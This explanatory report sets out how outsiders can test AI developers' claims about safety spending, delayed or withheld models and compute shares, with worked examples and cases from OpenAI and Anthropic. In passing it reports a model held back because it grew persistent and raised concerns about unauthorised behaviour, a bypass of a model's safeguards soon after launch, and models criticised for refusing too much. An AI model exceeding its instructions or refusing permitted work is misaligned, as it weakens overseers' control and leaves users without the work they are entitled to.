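# Checking How Much AI Developers Really Spend and Give Up for Safety

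## What a safety cost claim says and what it takes to check it

A safety cost claim is a developer's statement that it has spent or given up a certain amount for the sake of safety. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often make such claims when they postpone models, reserve chips, move staff or promise money. Safety here covers work that aims to keep AI models from doing harm: testing them for dangerous behaviour, research on making them follow human intentions (alignment), monitoring them in use, and protecting them from theft. Developers usually contrast it with capability research, which makes models better at tasks.

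Such claims drew attention in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to slow down. Outsiders disagreed about how much either company would really give up. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a commentator's close reading of the document that Anthropic filed before it sold shares to the public. It concluded that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". A month later, Anthropic announced that it was holding back its next model. Outsiders can make some progress on such a dispute by checking the amounts spent or given up, without settling what anyone at the company sincerely wants.

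### Time, compute, people and money

Developers claim four kinds of cost. Time is the simplest to announce. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the training of its next Claude model by at least six weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). A second kind is compute, the computing power of specialised chips, which developers measure in chip-hours, operations or dollars. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had secured is the best-known promise of this kind. Anthropic later estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

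Claims about people concern hiring and transfers. Nolan also reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others would follow. Other claims concern money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a new public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. Neither sum is for safety in the narrow sense, so it would be a mistake to count them as safety spending.

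### One test, several prices

Even for a single piece of work, the question "what did it cost?" has several correct answers. Suppose a company hires a red team, a group of testers who attack a system to find its flaws, for four weeks before releasing a chatbot. The testers look for dangerous answers, such as instructions for making a poison, but they also find ordinary faults, such as wrong advice about refunds. The company fixes both, which makes the product better as well as safer. The figures in this example are invented.

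The testers bill $300,000. The company's own engineers, who run the exercise, earn $100,000 over the four weeks, and renting the chips costs $200,000. The out-of-pocket cost, the money the company actually paid, is therefore $600,000. These costs leave the best records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research, notes that organisations already track research spending for budgets and tax, and that separating compute from labour is straightforward accounting. That accounting does not separate safety work from other work, however. Commitments also don't count as payments until the money is spent. For example, Anthropic will wholly own its public benefit fund, so the shares become money spent only when the fund gives something away.

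While the test runs, the chips cannot serve customers. If customers would have paid $500,000 for that time, the opportunity cost is $500,000, which is what the same resources would otherwise have brought in. This cost does not appear on any invoice. A claim that adds it to the $200,000 rent counts the chips twice, because the company owes the rent whatever it runs on them.

The opportunity cost of safety work depends on the best alternative use of the resources. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a developer that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, so every unit for safety comes out of one of the other two. Taking it from customers reduces services now, and taking it from capability research delays every later model. Gan cites an Anthropic filing that describes the company's compute as "a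 single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. If so, safety work on those chips displaces something valuable, whereas the opportunity cost of using chips that would have sat idle is close to zero.

Now suppose the company would have tested the chatbot anyway, because customers abandon a product that gives bad advice, and this ordinary test would have taken two weeks and cost half as much in testers' fees. The incremental cost is the part the company would not have incurred without the safety purpose. Here it is $150,000 for the testers plus $250,000 in lost sales, or $400,000. The engineers' salaries don't count, since the company would have paid them in either case. The value of what the engineers would have built in the two extra weeks should also count, but the company's accounts don't show it.

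The testers' bill is also a joint cost because it serves both safety and another purpose, so any split between them is a choice. Suppose 10 of the 40 flaws they found were dangerous, but they spent 70 percent of their hours looking for dangerous ones. Splitting the bill by flaws assigns $75,000 to safety and splitting it by hours assigns $210,000, and an auditor could not call either figure wrong.

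Joint costs are common in real claims. Anthropic describes its safety research as having "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had grown more persistent at its tasks and raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. This looks like another joint cost, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a poor product.

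Developers have to choose how to count work that serves both safety and capabilities, but they can settle on one rule and publish it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose counting compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Anthropic likewise left mixed work out of its 6 percent figure and called the result conservative, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, defend this bias, arguing that wrongly counting harmless work as capability research does less damage than wrongly counting capability research as harmless. Their purpose is to slow AI progress, but the rule also suits anyone testing a safety cost claim, because it errs against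 whoever makes the claim. It understates the cost when mixed work would not have been done without the safety purpose.

Under that strict rule, the red-team test might count as no safety cost, while a company that added up every payment and lost sale could put the cost of the same four weeks at $1.1 million.

### Why the size matters

The size of a cost matters because it is evidence of a company's priorities, whereas a company that cared little about safety could still declare that safety comes first. *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies to AI the idea of a costly signal, a pledge or action whose maker will suffer politically, reputationally or financially for failing to follow through. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* adds that a developer can more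 easily play safe when it knows that others are doing so. A cost is evidence of priorities only if outsiders can see it and it is large for the company. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, so its $200 million for research on jobs equals about two days of that spending. An announced cost may also bring a gain that offsets it. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the news of its delay, though one morning's trading cannot establish why. Openness for the sake of signalling also conflicts with privacy and security, as CSET points out.

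### Five questions

An outsider who wants to check a safety cost claim needs answers to five questions.

- Which activity? The developer has to name the work and give a rule for what counts. Westover and Sheffield set a sensible standard for such a rule: reasonable experts should largely agree on how it classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how useful the activity is. Without a rule, a company can raise its figure by relabelling, that is, by moving existing work into the safety category while nothing else changes.
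- Which period? A company that reports one week can pick the week. A pledge also needs an end date, or nobody can ever find that the company missed it.
- Measured how? The answer includes the unit, the records behind it and any conversions. Chips of different generations do different amounts of work in an hour, so a total in chip-hours means little without the conversion ratios.
- Compared with what? A share needs a denominator, the quantity that the developer divides the cost by, such as research compute, total compute or revenue.
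- What would have happened otherwise? This is the counterfactual, and both incremental and opportunity cost depend on it.

The counterfactual is the hardest part to establish, because nobody keeps records of events that did not happen. The closest substitute is a document older than the claim, such as a budget, a hiring plan or a launch schedule. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic moved pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. The report gives outsiders the original date, and someone with access to the company's documents could look for the plan that contained it. Where no such document exists, the counterfactual has to be estimated with a model of how the business works, and the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In Gan's baseline, for instance, the pace of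 research rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so halving capability research's share of compute slows that research by only about 29 percent.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supplied a good sentence to practise on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the company had "always devoted a substantial fraction of our efforts" to four things: research on AI's risks, measures against them, telling the public about them, and advocacy for regulation. The activity is a bundle: the essay links these words to items as different as a redacted risk report and testimony to a Senate committee. The period is the company's whole life. "Efforts" has no unit, and could mean hours, heads, dollars or chips. "Fraction" implies a denominator that Amodei does not name, and the sentence contains no counterfactual at all. An outsider could not show it to be true or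 false. A checkable version, with invented numbers, might read:

> From 1 July to 30 September 2026, 8 percent of the chip-hours we used for research and development went to projects whose sole purpose was to reduce harm from our models. We counted projects that also improve capability as capability research. The hours come from our job logs, and we converted them to a single chip type at the ratios below. In March, before we made this commitment, we approved a budget that allocated 5 percent to such projects.

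An outsider now knows to ask for the logs, a sample of the projects, the ratios and the March budget. The commitment accounts for three percentage points, since the company had already planned the other five. The new version is also much narrower than Amodei's sentence. Staff, publishing and lobbying would each need a separate statement, and combining them into one fraction would mean choosing a price for each.

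### Four grades of support

A precise claim can still be false, so readers also need to check the evidence for it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, wrote in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that Anthropic had made significant progress, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Support for a safety cost claim comes in four grades.

The weakest is a bare statement, where the developer asserts the cost and publishes nothing that would let others recompute it. A bare statement may include a number, such as "more than 100 employees". How much it is worth as evidence depends partly on where the developer makes it, since an essay on a chief executive's website carries less liability than a financial disclosure. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies report compute through channels with penalties for misreporting, starting with the safety framework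 required by SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and moving to financial disclosures.

The next grade is a published figure with the period it covers, the counting rule and the source of the records. For compute, Dean and Larsen would add an estimated error rate and short descriptions of, say, 30 projects not labeled as capability research, which the company would draw at random in proportion to the compute they used. The sample lets a reader judge the labels without seeing every job. Anthropic's 6 percent figure belongs in this grade. IT之家 reported that the company called its measures prototypes and listed independent verification among the problems still to solve. A reader can test a figure like this for consistency but still depends on the developer's own records.

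A figure has independent assurance when an outside practitioner has given an opinion, at a stated level of confidence, on whether the report follows stated criteria. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes regular compute reports that third-party auditors verify. The auditors would have to establish that the compute they can see follows the claimed split, and that there is no compute they can't see. A developer that gives safety 5 percent of its compute could report 9.5 percent by leaving half of its other compute out of the total, even if it recorded every listed job correctly. The criteria matter as much as hidden compute, because if they allow ordinary product testing to count as safety work, an honest auditor will confirm an inflated number. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who will monitor metrics such as its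 compute split, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That access makes assurance possible, and the evaluators would provide it by publishing an opinion on whether the reported figures follow fixed criteria.

The last grade is a figure with technical attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware or software about what ran on a chip. Attestation reduces the need to trust anyone's bookkeeping, but it covers only compute, not staff transfers or donations. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Even for compute, a signature can establish that a certain job occupied a certain number of chips for an hour, but the job's purpose is still a matter of judgement. Gan likewise says that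 compute can be detected and counted, and that telling safety research from capability research is harder. A developer that wants the strongest support for a safety share therefore needs attestation of the chip-hours and an independent reader to check which jobs are labelled as safety research.

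## Checking a claim that a launch was delayed or a model withheld

A launch delay is the gap between the day a model went on sale and the day it would have gone on sale without the safety work. Anyone can see the first date, but even the company's own managers can only estimate the second, which is called the counterfactual launch date.

A written launch plan helps in checking a claimed delay, although plans slip. Suppose a lab planned to launch a model on 1 March, launched it on 1 June, and now reports a three-month delay for safety. If its earlier models came out about three weeks behind plan, the likely date without the safety work was nearer 22 March. Suppose also that the chips the lab needed to serve the model arrived on 15 April. The lab could not have launched before then, so the safety work caused only the 47 days of delay from 15 April to 1 June. If the safety team had finished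 on 10 April, its work would have caused no delay, however long it took.

It also matters which date moved. A model has a date when pretraining starts, a date when training ends, a first day of use inside the company, a first sale to selected customers, and a general release. Moving one does not move the others by the same amount. Reporters mixed them up over Anthropic's delay of November 2026, which moved the start of pretraining. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described it as a six-week pause on the model's release. The article also quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models until it improved its misuse classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests), and that it had limited the use of one model inside the company. Of these three delays, only the one to pretraining had a stated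 length.

### Other reasons to wait

A company that delayed a launch for safety work may also have had other reasons to wait. The most common is a shortage of compute. A lab without enough chips cannot offer a large new model to everyone, and Anthropic was short enough to spend $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The product may also have been too slow, too expensive to run, or too unreliable to sell.

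A lab may also delay a launch because of legal risk. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for all customers (announcement quoted in Thompson 2026, *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*). A lab that fears such an order has a commercial reason to hold a model back. Marketing is another possible motive, and Thompson sympathises with cynics who think Anthropic describes its models as dangerous in order to advertise them. Finally, a lab may time a launch around a competitor's, or keep a model in reserve because it is already ahead.

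Several of these reasons can apply at once. To measure what a developer gave up for safety, it is enough to estimate how many weeks longer the delay was than the other reasons alone would have made it.

### Putting a price on a delay

Once there is an estimate of the delay, its cost follows from a short formula:

> Cost of delay = (extra profit per month × months of delay) − profit recovered later − costs avoided

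Extra profit is the profit the new model would have added to what the company earned without it. In a hypothetical example, the model would have brought in $500 million of extra revenue a month, with 40 percent left after the cost of serving customers. The extra profit is $200 million a month, so a two-month delay costs $400 million if every sale is lost for good. If customers later make 70 percent of the purchases they put off, the company recovers $280 million and the delay costs $120 million. If an earlier launch would also have led to $20 million of refunds and emergency repairs, the cost falls to $100 million.

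The share of delayed sales recovered later makes the most difference here, and it depends on what customers buy. A bank that wants a model to rewrite its old software can do the job in June instead of April and pay the same amount, but a subscription fee that would have been paid for April is lost. The share also depends on when the next model launches. If all later launches also move back by two months, the delayed model still gets its full time on the market, but if its successor arrives on the original date, the delayed model loses two months of sales at the end.

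The extra monthly revenue from a launch is hard to estimate from outside because AI companies grow quickly whether or not they launch anything. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a year, was $30 billion in April 2026. By June it had passed $47 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. Monthly revenue therefore rose from about $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion while the company was withholding its strongest model from the public. Crediting a new model with all the growth after its launch would greatly overstate the revenue lost to a delay.

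A sudden withdrawal gives a cleaner measurement. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its other models stayed available, so its sales records for the days before and after would show how much customers spent on the older models instead. Only the company and its auditors can see those records. The lost sales do not belong in a safety cost claim, because the government imposed the withdrawal.

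### When every chip is already sold

The formula changes for a lab that already sells all the compute it has. In the example above, the lab could find enough chips to serve the new customers. Suppose instead that every chip is busy serving an older model. The new model would bring in $500 million a month, but on chips that already bring in $400 million. The delay then costs the lab $100 million a month, or $200 million over two months, which is the premium customers would pay for the better model. The lab pays for the chips in either case, so the whole premium is profit and the 40 percent margin no longer applies. The lab can't recover much of it later, because the chips will still be full in June and a customer who waited can only take another customer's place. If the new model needs many more chips per answer, the premium may be zero.

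This reasoning depends on the lab being able to move chips freely between models. Anthropic has called its compute a fungible pool, but Gan notes that it warned in the same filing that leased or dedicated infrastructure could be poorly suited to its needs. Gan also calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. A lab like that has no spare capacity for customers partly by choice. It could launch the new model on chips taken from research, which would slow the research.

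### The tests, in order

The reader should look first for dated internal plans, because every other test is easier with an original launch date. The best ones involve outsiders, such as a chip reservation, a contract with a launch partner or an advertising booking, since a company can't easily backdate those. The reader should also check whether the plan already included time for a safety review. If it did, that review counts as time spent on safety but not as part of the delay.

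The next thing to look for is launch criteria that the company set beforehand. For example, if the company wrote down before testing that a filter must block a stated share of test attacks, the length of the delay depends on the test results. Without such a rule, the company can declare the filter good enough whenever it likes. The company also needs to define its terms. In a dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argued that the company had broken its own reporting rule and had never defined "public release".

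A company that delayed a launch for safety should be able to name the problems it found and show test results from the start and end of the delay. If nothing changed during that time, the company may have spent it on testing that found no problem, which is still a real cost, or on something unrelated to safety. Readers can use dated repair records to tell these cases apart. The records also help with joint costs, because they show whether engineers were fixing dangerous behaviour or ordinary faults.

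The company's usual gaps between releases and its rivals' launch dates are public. If a lab normally takes five months from the end of training to launch and took five months this time, safety work probably added little time, unless the lab had become faster at everything else. A launch in the same week as a competitor's is, on its own, only weak evidence that the competitor influenced the date, since large labs launch so often that dates coincide by chance.

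The last test is whether the company used the withheld model itself or sold it to selected customers. Those sales reduce the lost profit. Internal use can be worth even more, because a strong model speeds up the company's research while competitors go without it. Neither means the company was insincere about the restriction, but an outsider should subtract both benefits from the cost.

### Four cases from 2019 to 2025

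On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a text from a short prompt, but released only a small version because, it said, it feared malicious uses of the full one, such as fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the complete model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay of nearly nine months is beyond dispute, and OpenAI had said from the start that it would revisit its decision in six months. But OpenAI repaired nothing in the model during the delay, and it had no AI product to sell, so its lost profit under the formula is close to zero. Two graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model in August. Marketing remains a possible explanation, because withholding GPT-2 brought OpenAI a great deal of attention and lost it no sales.

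The first Claude model is a harder case. In February 2026 Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back for fear of starting an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026). Anthropic had given a similar account in March 2023, much closer to the events, when it wrote that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

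So the model existed, and the company used it internally. Anthropic's reason for waiting was how competitors might react, not a fault in the model, so the test of named findings does not apply. By that reasoning, the case for waiting would weaken once somebody else had started the race. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. That timing fits its account, but it also fits a small company that had an unfinished product and wanted to see whether anyone would pay for a chatbot. The size of the cost is almost impossible to check, because nobody had sold such a product before. If released earlier, Claude might have taken much of ChatGPT's market, or few people might have noticed it.

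OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023. The next month it wrote that it had spent more than six months making the model safer and better aligned before release. The dates are consistent with this, and OpenAI published examples of dangerous requests that an early version answered and the launch version refused. However, much of the same work improved the product. GPT-4 scored 40 percent higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, for example. Microsoft also revealed on launch day that GPT-4 was already running its new Bing search, which it had opened to a limited group in February. The delay may therefore have happened because the product was unfinished, and most of the seven months should be counted as work on both safety and the product. Forecasters whom OpenAI recruited predicted that waiting another six months would reduce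 the risk of speeding up the AI race, but the company did not wait.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed the launch of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first moved the launch from June to later in the summer because researchers had made an unexpected advance. On 11 July he postponed it again for more safety tests and said the company had planned to launch the following week. Outsiders rarely have a public planned date like this to measure a delay against. The model came out on 5 August, so the safety delay was about three weeks.

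OpenAI then reported that its researchers had trained the model to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and hacking, and that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. This is a dated plan with a stated test and a result. Because the result was reassuring, there was no fix to check. Competitor timing and product planning may also partly explain the delay, since the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model on the day Altman announced it, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after its own open model. The delay probably cost OpenAI little profit, because people can download an open-weight model for free.

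### Anthropic's Mythos models

The largest claim of this kind so far concerns Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In October 2026, Amodei replied on social media to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed ways the company seemed to be racing. Amodei listed nine safety decisions, starting with a four-month hold on Mythos (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He said that Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February and released one to the public in June, once its cyber safeguards were ready (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路*).

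The delay was at most four months, since every model needs some time between the end of training and launch, and GPT-4 took seven months. Anthropic also began supplying Mythos to some customers well before its public release in June. In April it announced Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work, which Fortune put at around 40 organisations, with partners including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. Critics who accused Anthropic of breaking its reporting rule said the launch partners had access weeks before that announcement.

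The evidence of a repair is fairly good. When the company released Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class, its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in its guardrails. Users can see these guardrails when Fable sends high-risk questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That makes pure marketing an unlikely explanation. Thompson, who sympathizes with the cynics, also found the cautious release justified. However, someone found a way around the safeguards shortly after launch.

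Scarce compute remains a possible reason for withholding Mythos from the public, because Anthropic is usually short of chips and a programme of 40 organisations uses far fewer of them than a public launch. A serving plan from early 2026 could settle the matter by showing whether Anthropic had enough chips to offer Mythos widely in April.

The formula can give a rough sense of scale. Anthropic earned roughly $3.2 billion a month between April and June. If releasing Mythos publicly would have raised that by 10 percent, which is a guess, a two-month delay cost about $640 million in sales. At the 40 percent margin used earlier, that is about $260 million in profit, before subtracting recovered sales and whatever the selected customers paid. If Anthropic had no spare chips, the loss would instead be the price premium, which could be higher or lower.

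Restrictions on a released model also cost a company sales, and customers soon complain about them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by September Anthropic had updated Fable and Mythos in response to criticism, including that they refused too much. A company loses a sale each time a filter wrongly blocks a useful request, and if it counts these losses as a safety cost, it should also report when it loosens the filter.

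### OpenAI's pause and restricted release

On 18 August 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had paused AI training for two weeks. Kahn (2026) linked the pause to a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, after which OpenAI also added security controls. The timing makes a safety or security motive plausible, but most companies, even those with no special concern for safety, stop the affected work after a serious security incident, if only to limit their legal liability. The pause may have been that kind of response, in which case OpenAI would have given up for safety only the days beyond an ordinary pause.

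A two-week pause in training also does not necessarily delay a launch by two weeks. If OpenAI used the chips for other work, it lost the difference in value between training and that work. OpenAI announced on 1 September that it would soon release its Astra model broadly. Whether the pause delayed that release depends on the date planned before the hack. If that date did not move, the pause cost little in lost sales, though it may have delayed a later model.

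According to Axios, OpenAI said Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first be able to use the model's strongest abilities in that area. OpenAI had defined the critical level in a published policy before it made this decision. The restriction costs OpenAI only the extra revenue from customers who would have paid more for those abilities. Axios also points to a commercial motive, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, and each needed to persuade governments that its models were acceptable and investors that its business was growing. Legal risk and marketing may both have contributed to the decision.

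### Anthropic's registration statement and its late start on a new model

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, describes the company's legal position on such choices. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. It may therefore accept a costly delay, but it does not have to accept any particular one. Mowshowitz read the October text as saying that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, and that any slowdown had to happen across the industry.

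Anthropic was more specific in the prospectus for its November share sale, where it said it had delayed the pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned parameters that make it work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports the passage, along with a warning that safety measures may slow the company's progress against competitors and affect its revenue. The delay is better evidence than the warning because it is a specific claim in a document that carries legal liability, while the warning gives no amount and would be true of almost any company.

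Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced what was probably the same delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now put at six weeks or more. He gave improving the model's alignment as a second reason and said that no incident had prompted the decision. He wrote that the company might extend the delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but he did not say how it would measure progress. The public therefore knows the old and new start dates and two areas of work, but has no launch criterion for judging in January whether Anthropic had kept to its plan.

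In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, one reader asked whether the announced pause simply meant that Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would now use its chips for later stages of training, as part of a natural cycle. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence. The start dates of Anthropic's earlier pretraining runs and its job schedule for November and December would answer the question much better than either argument. If the October filing did rule out slowing down alone, that is modest evidence that the company had not already planned the delay, although Anthropic may have regarded a six-week security delay as different from pacing.

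Anthropic also gives up less than the length of the delay suggests. Current Claude models stay on sale (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so any lost sales come when the next model arrives late. Anthropic's research continues during the pause, and any better methods it finds can go into the new model. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pause would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, compares the pause with Anthropic's experimental 14-day waiting period before new models may help to build their successors. Although the waiting period sounds shorter, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if kept up throughout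 a period of rapid AI progress.

Lifland's figure is a model's estimate of capability, not money, and Anthropic could still lose six weeks of sales if its next launch slips by the full amount. Amodei defended the delay as "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both men may be right. Because competitors keep working, a late start can erase much of a company's lead while hardly changing when the most dangerous systems arrive.

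## Checking a claimed share of computing power

Compute is easier to check than a launch delay, because the company that runs the chips can log every job, but logs can't be used to determine when a model would otherwise have launched. Developers usually express what they give to safety as a safety compute share, which is the compute they label as safety work divided by a stated total over a stated period. OpenAI promised such a share in 2023 without saying how it would count the compute or when it would deliver it.

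### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI wrote that over the following four years it would put "20% of the compute we've secured to date" towards working out how to align superintelligence. It called the new team its chief bet in basic research and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

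The team lasted ten months, until OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Kahn (2024) then reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team had never received close to a fifth. OpenAI revised its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between revisions. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely turned down the team's flex requests.

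Most of this account rests on unnamed sources. About six people familiar with the team's work spoke to Kahn anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They agreed that the team got far less than 20 percent of the July 2023 compute, but disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and one said it had been there from the start. Leike complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the story of a shortage but doesn't show how large it was. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

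According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Tech Brew's summary does not identify who supplied the figure or the total it is a share of, so the figure is better treated as a lead than as a measurement.

In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment. The company replied that it had promised AI safety work "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", spread over several years. It said it had always meant the commitment to apply to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that it was still keeping to it.

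OpenAI's reply and Kahn's report can both be true, because Kahn's sources described what one team received, while OpenAI was describing the whole company. The 2023 announcement did mention other teams. But the reply changed the purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety, which is much broader and could include, for example, the filters that stop a chatbot from helping with everyday fraud. OpenAI would have needed those filters anyway. The reply also changed "four years" to "a multi-year period", which has no end date.

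### How far the wording stretches

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The figure might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had 100 chips in July 2023 and tripled its fleet every year. The growth rate is only an illustration. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's total, but that does not show that it tripled each year. The table gives the compute OpenAI would owe as a percentage of each year's fleet.

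| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the whole fleet, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 percent of the 2023 chips, every year | 20 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 5 percent of the 2023 chips a year | 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 percent of the 2023 chips for three years, then 17 percent | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

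The phrase "secured to date" rules out the top row, although headlines and the senators' question left the phrase out and so suggested that row. Over four years, the top row would require 40 times as much compute from OpenAI as using 5 percent of the 2023 chips each year. The growth rate matters less than the choice of row. Even if the fleet only doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 chips would shrink to 2.5 percent of the fleet by the fourth year, and 5 percent of them would shrink to 0.6 percent.

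The word "secured" might cover only the chips that OpenAI was already running in July 2023, or it might also cover chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger.

The wording also allowed OpenAI to wait. If it left all of the smaller promise to the last year, it would need only 0.7 percent of that year's fleet. Waiting makes the promise cheaper but probably also less useful. In Gan's model, safety work is worth more early on because what researchers learn then reduces the danger at every later stage.

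If the reported 1 to 2 percent is right, and is a share of the fleet at the time, OpenAI fell short in the first year in every row except the last. That did not necessarily break the pledge, whose four years run until July 2027. The old hardware is also consistent with the pledge, because any chip OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is old by now.

OpenAI could settle the matter with three records: the size of its compute stock in July 2023, its quarterly compute budgets since then, and a list of the projects it counts towards the 20 percent. The budgets should be the easiest to find, if the company has kept them.

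### Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent

Anthropic's figure is easier to check than OpenAI's because it describes compute Anthropic had already used. In measurements published on 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July.

Anthropic left mixed work out of the safety share, and IT之家 reported that it also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which it counted separately. Both omissions lower the 6 percent figure, so it may understate what Anthropic does for safety. Anthropic cautioned that the share is a poor measure of its overall effort because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. It expected the numbers to change if AI companies agreed to slow down together.

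IT之家 explains what counted as safety but not how Anthropic sorted individual jobs. This is a serious gap because the figure depends on how a person or program applied the rule for mixed work. The site gives far more detail about how Anthropic measured the amount of research AI performs. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and documents, and arranged them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated they were. If Anthropic also used Claude to label its compute jobs, a checker should ask how often a human reviewer would have chosen a different label.

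Press reports disagree about another figure, 12 percent. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven research took up about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute, which would not show how much went to safety. IT之家 reported that safety work took up 12 percent of the compute within AI-driven research, which would make safety's share there twice its share of research in general. IT之家's version seems to fit better, because the measurement was about how compute divides between AI development and safety. A reader who sees "12 percent for safety" quoted should check which total it refers to.

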